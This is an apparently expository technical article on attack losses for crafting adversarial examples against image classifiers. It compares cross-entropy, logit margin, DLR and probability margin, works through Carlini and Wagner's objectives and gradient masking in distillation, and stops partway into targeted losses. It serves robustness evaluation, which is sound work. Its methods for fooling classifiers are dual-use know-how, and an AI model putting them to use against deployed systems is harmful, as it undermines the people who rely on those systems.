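# Loss functions for adversarial examples with sparsity, confidence and target constraints

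## What the attacker wants, stated as a constrained problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list. A faint pattern added to a photograph of a vehicle can make the classifier return "ostrich" while a person still sees the vehicle. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers demonstrated the effect on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a way to produce such inputs for neural networks using gradient-based optimisation.

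Testers look for adversarial examples because random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). A search that aims for failure can do much better, but the tester has to specify which wrong answer counts, how confident the classifier must be in it, and how much of the input may change.

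### The classifier and its input

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Each number is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels, so x has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 entries. In general, x has d entries.

For each class i the network computes a raw score z_i(x), the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

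p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability because the softmax keeps the order. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship. The probabilities are then 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the answer is "cat".

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of d numbers, and submits x + δ. Every entry of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be an image, a requirement called a box constraint. Image files are stricter because they store only whole numbers from 0 to 255. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ignore the whole-number requirement while they search and round at the end. Rounding slightly weakens an attack and can undo one with a very small perturbation, so they count an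 attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

### Four goals, from easy to hard

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranks attackers' goals by difficulty. The easiest is to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. If the cat photograph's logits move to 4, 3.5 and 1, the probability of "cat" drops from 0.867 to 0.604, but the answer is still "cat". Few people have pursued this goal for its own sake, and the 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* lists it as unexplored in the literature.

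An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. For the cat photograph, that answer is likely to be "dog", since its logit starts only 2 below that of "cat". A targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong class t that the attacker chose beforehand. If t is "ship", the attacker must raise the lowest logit above the other two. Papernot and colleagues distinguish an attacker who may build the input from scratch, even from noise, from one who must start with a given image. Only the second produces adversarial examples in the sense used here.

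The hardest goal adds a confidence requirement. The margin of t, which is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, must be at least κ. If the logits are 3, 2 and 5, and "ship" has the 5, its margin is 2, which satisfies κ = 2 but not κ = 3. Carlini and Wagner include κ as a parameter in their attack. From the untargeted goal upwards, any perturbation that achieves one goal also achieves the easier goal before it, so the smallest successful perturbation can only stay the same size or grow as the goals get harder.

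The right goal depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. An untargeted test that also counted harmless programs flagged as malware would then measure the wrong thing.

### How large is a perturbation?

Most work measures δ with one of four sizes, all written ℓp. For p of 1 or more, the formula is

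‖δ‖_p = (Σ_i |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

As p grows, the ℓp size approaches the ℓ∞ size, which is the largest single change. The ℓ0 size is the number of nonzero entries. It is not a true norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is still called one.

An image of two colour pixels has six entries. The perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0, 0) changes two colour values of the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. Another perturbation adds 0.2 to all six entries.

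| Size | How to compute it | Two values changed | All six changed by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, colour values | count the non-zero entries | 2 | 6 |
| ℓ0, pixels | count the pixels with any non-zero entry | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two have nearly the same ℓ2 size. A limit of 0.3 on the ℓ∞ size allows only the second, while a limit of one changed pixel allows only the first. None of these measures of size matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

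The first two rows of the table reflect a disagreement in the literature about how to count changes to a colour pixel. Carlini and Wagner count one change per pixel, however many of its three colour values differ, and do not consider separate counting meaningful for an attacker. The attack of Papernot and colleagues counts each colour value, so one pixel can count as three changes. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024), a more recent attack that minimises the number of changes, also counts each value separately, treating a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 independent entries.

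An ℓ0 result can't be interpreted without knowing whether its limit counts pixels or colour values. A limit of k pixels allows up to 3k colour values to change, so it can be much looser than a limit of k colour values. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested its attack with both kinds of limit on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ1 perturbations. The network's error rate reached 81.0% when the attack could change 24 pixels, and 38.3% when it could change 24 colour values.

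### The exact problem, and why gradients cannot solve it

A targeted attack that changes as little of the image as possible is now easy to write down:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ over δ
subject to C(x + δ) = t
and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

For an untargeted attack, the first constraint becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct class. For a targeted attack with a required confidence margin κ, it becomes z_t(x + δ) − max_{i≠t} z_i(x + δ) ≥ κ. If the classifier already gets x wrong, δ = 0 solves the untargeted problem, so evaluators have to say whether such inputs count as successes.

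The formulation goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial examples". They sought the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 size that gives the image a chosen label and keeps every pixel in range. Solving this exactly was too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss on the chosen label, using box-constrained L-BFGS to keep pixels in range. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. Neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation. The method still found a close adversarial example, hard to tell from the original by eye, for every image they tried on every network they studied.

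Gradient methods fail on two parts of the exact problem. A gradient gives the slope of a quantity for each entry of the input, which is the rate at which the quantity changes as that entry changes a little. One of the two parts is the classifier's answer, which stays "cat" over a whole region of inputs and then switches to "dog" at the boundary, so its slope is zero inside the region and undefined at the boundary. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore describes the search as initially a discrete optimisation problem. The logits that determine the answer change gradually, so an attack loss built from them gives the optimiser a slope to follow.

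The pixel count has the same defect, and there are no underlying logits to use in its place. Shrinking one entry of δ from 0.4 to 0.01 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops by one only when the entry reaches exactly 0, whereas the ℓ2 size falls steadily as the entry shrinks. The attacker also can't try every set of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them, even before choosing colours. Cinà and colleagues note that finding minimum-ℓ0 solutions is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Practical attacks either replace the count with a smooth surrogate or search over sets of pixels without trying them all.

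### Smallest perturbation, or worst error within a limit

The problem above is a minimum-norm attack: it fixes the error and looks for the smallest perturbation. A fixed-budget attack turns this round. It fixes a limit ε on the size and looks for the worst error inside it:

minimise L(x + δ) over δ
subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε
and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here L is the attack loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the answer the attacker wants. When the limit is on the number of changed pixels, ε is a whole number k, and the attacker may change up to k pixels to any valid colour.

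The sign of L varies between papers. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) follows a common convention in which the untargeted attacker maximises the loss on the correct label and the targeted attacker minimises the loss on the target label. From here on, the attacker always minimises L, so a lower L means the attack is closer to success. In an untargeted attack, L can be the margin of the correct class, z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, which is negative when the answer is wrong. In a targeted attack, L can be the margin of the target with its sign reversed, max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, which has to fall to −κ or lower. A loss that is maximised in its original paper needs a minus sign here.

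*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, treats the two versions as different ways of handling the same trade-off. Minimising L favours confident errors and large perturbations, while minimising the perturbation's size favours errors that only just succeed. A minimum-norm attack therefore tends to stop at the boundary unless the tester includes κ in the constraint, whereas a fixed-budget attack can use the rest of its budget to increase confidence.

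A fixed-budget attack also measures something different from a minimum-norm attack. It gives the robust accuracy at one ε, which is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each input, and the share of inputs with a distance above any given ε is the robust accuracy at that ε. The difference matters when ranking models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget of AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, away from its standard value. Under the ℓ2 size, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. A single budget is enough if the tester knows the limit that a real attacker faces. Otherwise, it is safer to report the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

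### What the attacker knows

Only an attacker with access to the model's internals can compute its gradients directly. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can only send inputs and read outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. Among black-box attackers, score-based ones see the logits or probabilities and can estimate gradients from them with many queries, while decision-based ones see only the final label.

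The discussion below assumes white-box access by default, even though few real attackers have it, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues add the cryptographic principle that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret.

### An attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial example with 12 changed pixels, the smallest possible number is at most 12. If it finds nothing within the budget, either no adversarial example exists there or the attack missed it. Attacks can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, because the distances they report are at least as large as the true minimums and the robust accuracy they report is at least as high as the true value. Lower bounds on these quantities require a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that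 no perturbation up to a given size changes the model's answer, which is much harder to obtain.

The bound can be very loose. Croce and colleagues let several attacks change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each ImageNet photograph, all against the same standard network. A gradient-based attack adapted from that of Papernot and colleagues left the network with 57.4% accuracy. A stronger gradient-based attack left it with 13.0%, and their own random search, which used only the network's scores, left it with 1.8%. Gradients gave no advantage here, a sign that they are badly suited to the pixel count.

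*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that common attacks overestimate robustness because the losses they optimise do not match the classification error they are meant to cause. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) gives a practical example, using classifiers that read the bubbles on ballots. The study first attacked with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on, and set the ℓ∞ limit to 255/255. At that limit the attacker can give every pixel any value, and so can replace a filled bubble with an empty one. The true robust accuracy of any classifier that can tell the two apart is therefore 0%. Even after extensive tuning, the attack did not bring one of the models down to 0%. That model's remaining accuracy was an artefact of the attack, and the study switched to a loss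 built on the difference between the logits.

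## The term that rewards misclassification

The condition C(x + δ) ≠ y gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so an attack replaces it with a loss that falls as the classifier comes closer to a wrong answer. Many functions do this, and the choice of function can determine the result of an evaluation. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one CIFAR-10 defence several times with the same perturbation limit and 100 steps, changing only the loss. The model's robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% when the loss was the difference between two logits.

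### Four losses and their gradients

Take an untargeted attack on an input of class y, and let m be the strongest rival, meaning the wrong class with the largest logit. Four losses account for most current attacks. In the form that the attacker minimises, they are:

- cross-entropy: L_CE = log p_y
- logit margin: L_M = z_y − z_m
- difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): L_DLR = (z_y − z_m) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)
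- probability margin: L_PM = p_y − p_m

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Training minimises −log p_y, so the attacker's cross-entropy has the opposite sign. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced both the DLR and AutoAttack.

The gradient of each loss with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, ∇z_i. For a correctly classified input, with D = z_y − z₍₃₎, the four gradients are:

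∇L_CE = (1 − p_y) ∇z_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

∇L_M = ∇z_y − ∇z_m

∇L_DLR = [(z_m − z₍₃₎) ∇z_y − D ∇z_m + (z_y − z_m) ∇z₍₃₎] / D²

∇L_PM = p_y (1 − p_y + p_m) ∇z_y − p_m (1 + p_y − p_m) ∇z_m − (p_y − p_m) Σ_{i≠y,m} p_i ∇z_i

A descent step tends to lower the logits with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. Cross-entropy lowers the correct class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability. The logit margin acts on only two logits, always with full weight. The DLR also lowers the third-largest logit, which favours points where the strongest wrong class has a logit well above the rest.

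Suppose a four-class network gives an input the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and class 1 is correct. The probabilities are 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. A second network multiplies all the first network's logits by ten, giving (50, 30, 10, 0) here, so it predicts the same class on every input. The table gives both networks' weights relative to the original logits, so the second network's weights include the factor of ten. Weights below 10⁻¹⁵ appear as 0.

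| Loss | Value | Weights on the four logits | Value, logits × 10 | Weights, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.149 | 0.138, −0.117, −0.016, −0.006 | −2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸, −2 × 10⁻⁸, 0, 0 |
| Logit margin | 2 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 20 | 10, −10, 0, 0 |
| DLR | 0.5 | 0.125, −0.25, 0.125, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125, −0.25, 0.125, 0 |
| Probability margin | 0.745 | 0.220, −0.204, −0.012, −0.004 | 1.000 | 4 × 10⁻⁸, −4 × 10⁻⁸, 0, 0 |

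Only the DLR loss keeps the same value and gradient. The margin loss's gradient becomes ten times longer but points in the same direction. The gradients of the two probability-based losses shrink by a factor of several million.

Rounding shrinks the gradient further. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, so the computed weight 1 − p_y on the correct class is exactly 0. If the logits grow by a factor of 100 instead of 10, the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which also rounds to 0. Every weight in the cross-entropy gradient is then 0, and the attack can't update the input.

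### The margin as a sum of two cross-entropies

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the margin is the sum of an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy. The derivation takes two lines. By the definition of the softmax, log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), so

log p_y − log p_m = (z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j)) − (z_m − log Σ_j exp(z_j)) = z_y − z_m

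log p_y is the untargeted cross-entropy, which pushes the input away from the correct class. −log p_m is a targeted cross-entropy whose target is the incorrect class with the highest logit. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the two terms are −0.149 and 2.149, which add up to the margin of 2.

This explains why the margin still has a useful gradient when the network is confident. As p_y approaches 1, the gradient of the untargeted term fades, but the targeted term's weight on the rival's logit has size 1 − p_m, which approaches 1.

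The probability margin combines the same two gradients with different weights:

∇L_PM = p_y ∇(log p_y) + p_m ∇(−log p_m)

On a confident network, p_y is close to 1 but multiplies a gradient that is already near zero, while p_m is close to 0 and multiplies the gradient that is still large, so both terms vanish. At the decision boundary the two probabilities are equal, and the gradient of the probability margin has the same direction as that of the logit margin. In between, it keeps some weight on the other wrong classes. Xie and colleagues attribute the loss's strength to this mixture, which lets the attack explore several wrong classes early and concentrate on one as it nears the boundary.

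### When cross-entropy prefers the right answer

Cross-entropy has another weakness, unrelated to rounding. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample in which the attacker can reach two outputs, one misclassified and one correctly classified, and maximizing cross-entropy leads to the correctly classified one.

Suppose there are ten classes and class 1 is correct. Output A gives class 1 a probability of 0.11, class 2 a probability of 0.09 and each of the other eight 0.10, so the classifier is still right, though barely. Output B gives class 1 a probability of 0.49, class 2 a probability of 0.51 and the rest almost nothing, so the classifier is wrong. The training cross-entropy, −log p_1, is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B. An attacker who maximises this loss chooses A over B and reports that the model withstood the attack.

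The logit margin ranks A and B correctly. It is log(0.11/0.10) = 0.095 for A and log(0.49/0.51) = −0.040 for B, so an attacker who minimises it chooses B. The DLR and the probability margin always have the same sign as the logit margin, so minimising either one also leads to B.

If p_y is above one half, the answer must be right, and if p_y is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability. For ten classes, a training cross-entropy below log 2 = 0.69 therefore guarantees a correct answer, and one above log 10 = 2.30 guarantees an error. Between those values, either is possible. With two classes the two thresholds are equal, and with a thousand the uncertain range is from 0.69 to 6.91.

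Robey and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the smallest margin, z_y − z_j, over all wrong classes j and all allowed perturbations. If it is negative, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. Otherwise, no allowed perturbation makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. The guarantee covers only the true minimum, which gradient descent on a neural network may miss. Using the margin therefore removes the mismatch between loss and error, but the search remains difficult.

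The guarantee also covers only one input and one model, so an evaluator can't use it to rank models by the loss that an attack reaches. Multiplying a network's logits by ten multiplies its margins by ten without changing its answers. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for attackers who may shift the whole data distribution by a limited distance, which includes the usual limit on each input as a special case. Under cross-entropy, the DLR or the margin, a model with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than a model with perfect robust accuracy. The only losses that always rank models correctly are positive multiples of the error count, plus an offset for each label. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that cross-entropy and the error count rank in opposite orders. Evaluators should therefore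 report the number of errors, even when they use the loss to guide the search.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

In the best-known comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives for targeted attacks. They wanted a function f that is zero or negative if and only if the classifier returns the target t. They minimised the size of the perturbation δ plus c · f(x + δ), where c is the penalty weight on the attack loss.

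They ran each objective on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they searched for c in 20 steps and ran Adam, an optimiser that scales each entry's step by the recent size of its gradient, for 10,000 iterations at each value. The table gives their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one of their three methods for keeping pixels in range. The objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. Distortion is the mean ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations. The notation (e)⁺ means max(e, 0), and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of it.

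| Objective, as printed | Meets "if and only if"? | Random target: distortion, success | Hardest target: distortion, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = −(cross-entropy for t) + 1 | no | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| f2 = (max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t)⁺ | yes | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| f3 = softplus(max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t) − log 2 | yes | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| f4 = (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | one direction only | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
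| f5 = −log(2p_t − 2) | no | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
| f6 = (max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t)⁺ | yes | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| f7 = softplus(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t) − log 2 | yes | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

Ignoring ties, four of the seven functions meet the condition, namely f2, f3, f6 and f7. Each is zero or below exactly when no other class exceeds the target. f4 reaches zero only when p_t is at least 0.5, which guarantees success. But with more than two classes, the target can be the most likely class at p_t = 0.4, where f4 is still positive.

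The experiment can't have used f1 and f5 as printed. The cross-entropy for t is −log p_t, so f1 equals log p_t + 1, and minimising it makes the target less likely. It falls to zero when p_t drops to 0.37. With the sign reversed, minimising f1 makes the target more likely, but it still reaches zero at p_t = 0.37, where another class may be more likely, with a probability of 0.5. (With logarithms to base 2, the threshold would be 0.5, as for f4.) In f5, 2p_t − 2 is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1, so its logarithm is undefined.

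The natural correction to f5 is −log(2p_t), which reaches zero at p_t = 0.5. This differs from a sign-corrected f1 only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. The table nevertheless shows clearly different distortions for f1 and f5, so the formulas alone don't explain what the code computed.

The objectives f6 and f7, which use the logit margin, always succeeded and needed small perturbations. Applying the same two functions to probabilities gives f2 and f3, which failed on more than half of the random targets. The low mean distortions of f2 and f3 are misleading because they cover only the successes, which were presumably the easy cases. Cross-entropy, f1, always succeeded but needed 25% more distortion than f6 for a random target. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but their table supports this only among the objectives that never failed.

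### The changing gradient

Their explanation starts from the observation that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. They checked this on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and found correlations above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

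No single penalty weight c works well both at the original image and near an adversarial example. Near the original image the gradient of p_t is tiny, so the attack moves only if c is very large. Once it has moved, the gradient grows exponentially, and with the same c the size of the perturbation has almost no effect on the optimisation. Carlini and Wagner report that the average c for f4 was about a million. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000.

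f2 shows the same trouble under a different method of keeping the pixels in range, where the attack clips them after every step. Its success rate on random targets rose to 74%, but its mean distortion rose to 15.06, more than four times that of f6. The largest possible distortion of an MNIST image, with all 784 pixels switched from black to white, is 28.

The explanation fits f2, f3 and f4 but not f1, although Carlini and Wagner also apply it to f1 and attribute the measured gradients to f1. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) analyses the targeted cross-entropy in three stages. While the network is confident in some other class r, the gradient is approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_t, which is the full gradient of a margin. The gradient weakens when the network is unsure and vanishes only once the network is confident in the target.

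With logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and class 4 as the target, minimising −log p_4 gives a gradient of −0.994 on the target's logit, while minimising 0.5 − p_4, as f4 does, gives −0.006. The measured rise from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ is what one would expect of f4, so the paper most likely mixed up the two labels. If so, the extra distortion of f1 has no established cause.

Ozbulak and colleagues also show that a targeted cross-entropy loss can't push the input any further into the target class once that class has nearly all the probability. The logit margin can still do so, which matters for attacks that must reach a given level of confidence.

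### Defensive distillation and other large logits

Vanishing gradients once made defensive distillation, a weak defence, look almost perfect. The method trains a network with a softened softmax, which divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature. A second network with the same architecture then learns from the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, but runs with T = 1 in use. Earlier attacks succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time on distilled ones.

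Training makes the second network's logits about T times larger, to make up for the division by T. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. When T is removed, the softmax assigns nearly all the probability to one class, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds most of the other probabilities, and the gradients, to 0.

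The failing attacks included the original box-constrained L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises a targeted cross-entropy. In exact arithmetic, the gradient of that loss would be at full strength here, as the three-stage analysis shows. The attacks presumably failed because the software computed the softmax first, rounded a probability to 0, and then took its logarithm. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax fixed the problem, as did replacing the cross-entropy with a logit margin.

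With the logit margin, Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image. Distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distortion for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so it gave some protection, but far less than the earlier success rates suggested. On MNIST, raising the temperature T from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the distance to the closest adversarial example they found (correlation −0.05). The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, still failed after they divided the logits by T, and this result remained unexplained.

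Later defences had the same problem even though they didn't use a temperature. Croce and Hein attacked a 2019 CIFAR-10 model using cross-entropy and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result to the nearest point within the perturbation limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. On the unmodified model, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the model's predictions, gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

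Yu and colleagues turn this repair into a loss. They assume the rounding error is at most a fixed amount, about 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the relative error grows as the true gradient shrinks and reaches 100% when the gradient rounds to zero. Multiplying the logits by a factor s before the softmax makes the weight on the correct class s(1 − p_y), where p_y now depends on s. The weight is small when s is large, because 1 − p_y approaches zero, and also when s is small, because the weight is proportional to s. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the weight is 0.07 at s = 0.1, peaks at 0.19 near s = 0.55, and falls to 0.14 at s = 1.

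An earlier loss by two of the same researchers divided the logits by the gap between the two largest. The new version recalculates the best factor before each step. The older rule gives s = 0.5 in this example, which is already close to the peak, so the gain is small. On the defence from the start of this section, the older rule left 40.15% robust accuracy and the new one 40.12%. Either rule lowers robust accuracy under cross-entropy from 79% to about the level reached with the logit margin.

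### Comparisons on robust models

The differences between losses are usually smaller on models trained to resist attacks, which are the models evaluators mostly work with. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the logit margin and 48.53% under the DLR. With the best of their ordinary PGD variants, accuracy was nearly the same under the margin (50.42%) and the DLR (50.47%), and again more than four points higher under cross-entropy.

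The reason for preferring the DLR is visible in the results for individual models but not in the averages. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR and never more than 5 points better. Under an ℓ2 limit, the three losses hardly differed.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) brought the probability margin into this comparison in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. Their attack, GAMA, adds a term to the margin that rewards any change in the output probabilities and fades out during the attack. They also tested the margin without that term, using 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a common robust training method. Accuracy fell to 55.61% with cross-entropy, 54.19% with the logit margin and 53.94% with the probability margin. The full attack lowered it to 53.29%, so the extra term and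 a better starting point together contributed more than the switch from logits to probabilities.

Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin on 29 of the highest-ranked robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. With PGD, it gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four losses on every model. Its advantage over the next-best loss ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, as one would expect if the benefit comes from taking several wrong classes into account.

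The table shows robust accuracy in per cent after 100 steps. The last two rows come from Yu and colleagues, who used GAMA instead of the plain probability margin.

| Model and data | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 92.16 | 70.65 | 68.65 | 68.62 | 68.47 |
| XCiT-M12, CIFAR-100 | 69.20 | 38.87 | 36.15 | 35.80 | 35.16 |
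| Swin-B, ImageNet | 76.22 | 57.26 | 56.69 | 56.28 | 54.93 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 77.48 | 58.42 | 59.17 | 58.63 | 57.24 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 55.21 | 54.11 | 53.94 | 53.38 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.12 | 45.10 | 40.07 | 79.69 |

Cross-entropy is not always the weakest loss. On ConvNeXt-L it beat both the margin and the DLR, and in Yu and colleagues' tests it beat the margin on all five MNIST models. The DLR lost its advantage on the newer models, where the logit margin did at least slightly better on 28 of the 29. The 43 models from 2020 included several defences that distorted their gradients, and the DLR's reputation probably comes from its results on these.

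A better loss can also greatly reduce computation. Xie and colleagues built a full attack based on the probability margin. Its first 25 steps use only one of the two probabilities, and the remaining 75 use their difference. On all 29 models, the result was within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took about 3% of the time. But no single loss is enough in every case. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called MMA, the best loss that Yu and colleagues compared left 47.05% accuracy, while AutoAttack's four attacks together left 39.76%.

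### Why the probability margin failed first and succeeded later

In Carlini and Wagner's test, the probability margin (their f2) failed on 56% of random targets, while the logit margin never failed. But from 2020 onwards, the probability margin beat the logit margin on nearly every robust model. The most plausible explanation is that the earlier and later attacks use the gradient differently.

Carlini and Wagner minimised ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ). The gradient of the size term is 2δ, so the attack stops where the two gradients cancel, at a distance of c‖∇f‖/2 from the original. Because this distance depends on the length of ∇f, no fixed c works well if that length changes by a factor of 500,000 during the attack. An attack with a fixed budget has no size term and no c. Its sign steps ignore the length of the gradient, so a weight of 10⁻⁶ moves a pixel as far as a weight of 1.

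Changing the optimiser provides a partial test, since Carlini and Wagner used Adam and the later attacks used sign steps. Xie and colleagues repeated their comparison with Adam inside a fixed budget, on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models. The attacks generally became weaker, but the probability margin still beat the logit margin on all six models, for instance by 55.98% to 56.92% on Swin-B, so its advantage does not depend on sign steps. Adam also evens out the length of the gradient, but in the penalty form it acts on the sum of the two terms and can't correct the balance between them. This points to the competing size term as the cause of the early failure.

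The other result, for the defence in the last row of the table, shows that the probability margin needs more than a fixed budget and sign steps. The model is apparently the one whose logits Croce and Hein divided. GAMA reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.69%, while the logit margin reduced it to 40.07%. GAMA beat the logit margin on all 14 of the other CIFAR-10 models under the same type of limit. Sign steps can use a very small gradient, but not one that has rounded to zero. GAMA's extra term doesn't help, because it also depends on the probabilities.

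GAMA was also 4.6 to 8.1 points worse than cross-entropy on all five models that Yu and colleagues attacked under an ℓ2 limit. Yu and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the length of the gradient may matter again here, because attacks under that limit usually follow the gradient itself and not its sign.

This explanation is still an inference, because none of these studies ran the probability margin in both forms on the same network. Other differences could have contributed. Carlini and Wagner attacked undefended networks, which tend to be more confident than robust ones, and they aimed at chosen targets. The target mattered in their results, where f2 succeeded on 80% of images when they counted only the easiest wrong class and on 18% with the hardest. An untargeted attack can take the easiest class, but even for that class the logit margin succeeded every time.

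The logit margin is therefore the safer choice for an attack that penalizes the size of the perturbation. Within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the probability margin is the strongest single loss on most robust models if its gradient does not vanish. An evaluator can check for vanishing gradients by counting the zero entries in the gradient before the first step and by repeating the attack with the logit margin or the DLR.

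## Choosing which wrong class to aim for

With an untargeted loss, the search can end at whichever wrong class it reaches first. A targeted attack has to give one particular class t the highest score, which changes both the loss and the size of the perturbation.

### The targeted losses

The targeted attacker minimises one of these:

- targeted cross-entropy: −log p_t
- targeted margin: max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t
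- targeted DLR: (z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Targeted cross-entropy has the gradient −(1 − p_t) ∇z_t + Σ_{i≠t} p_i ∇z_i. A descent step raises the target's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. The targeted margin compares the target t only with the other class that has the highest logit. That class is the correct one at first, but a third class can replace it later.

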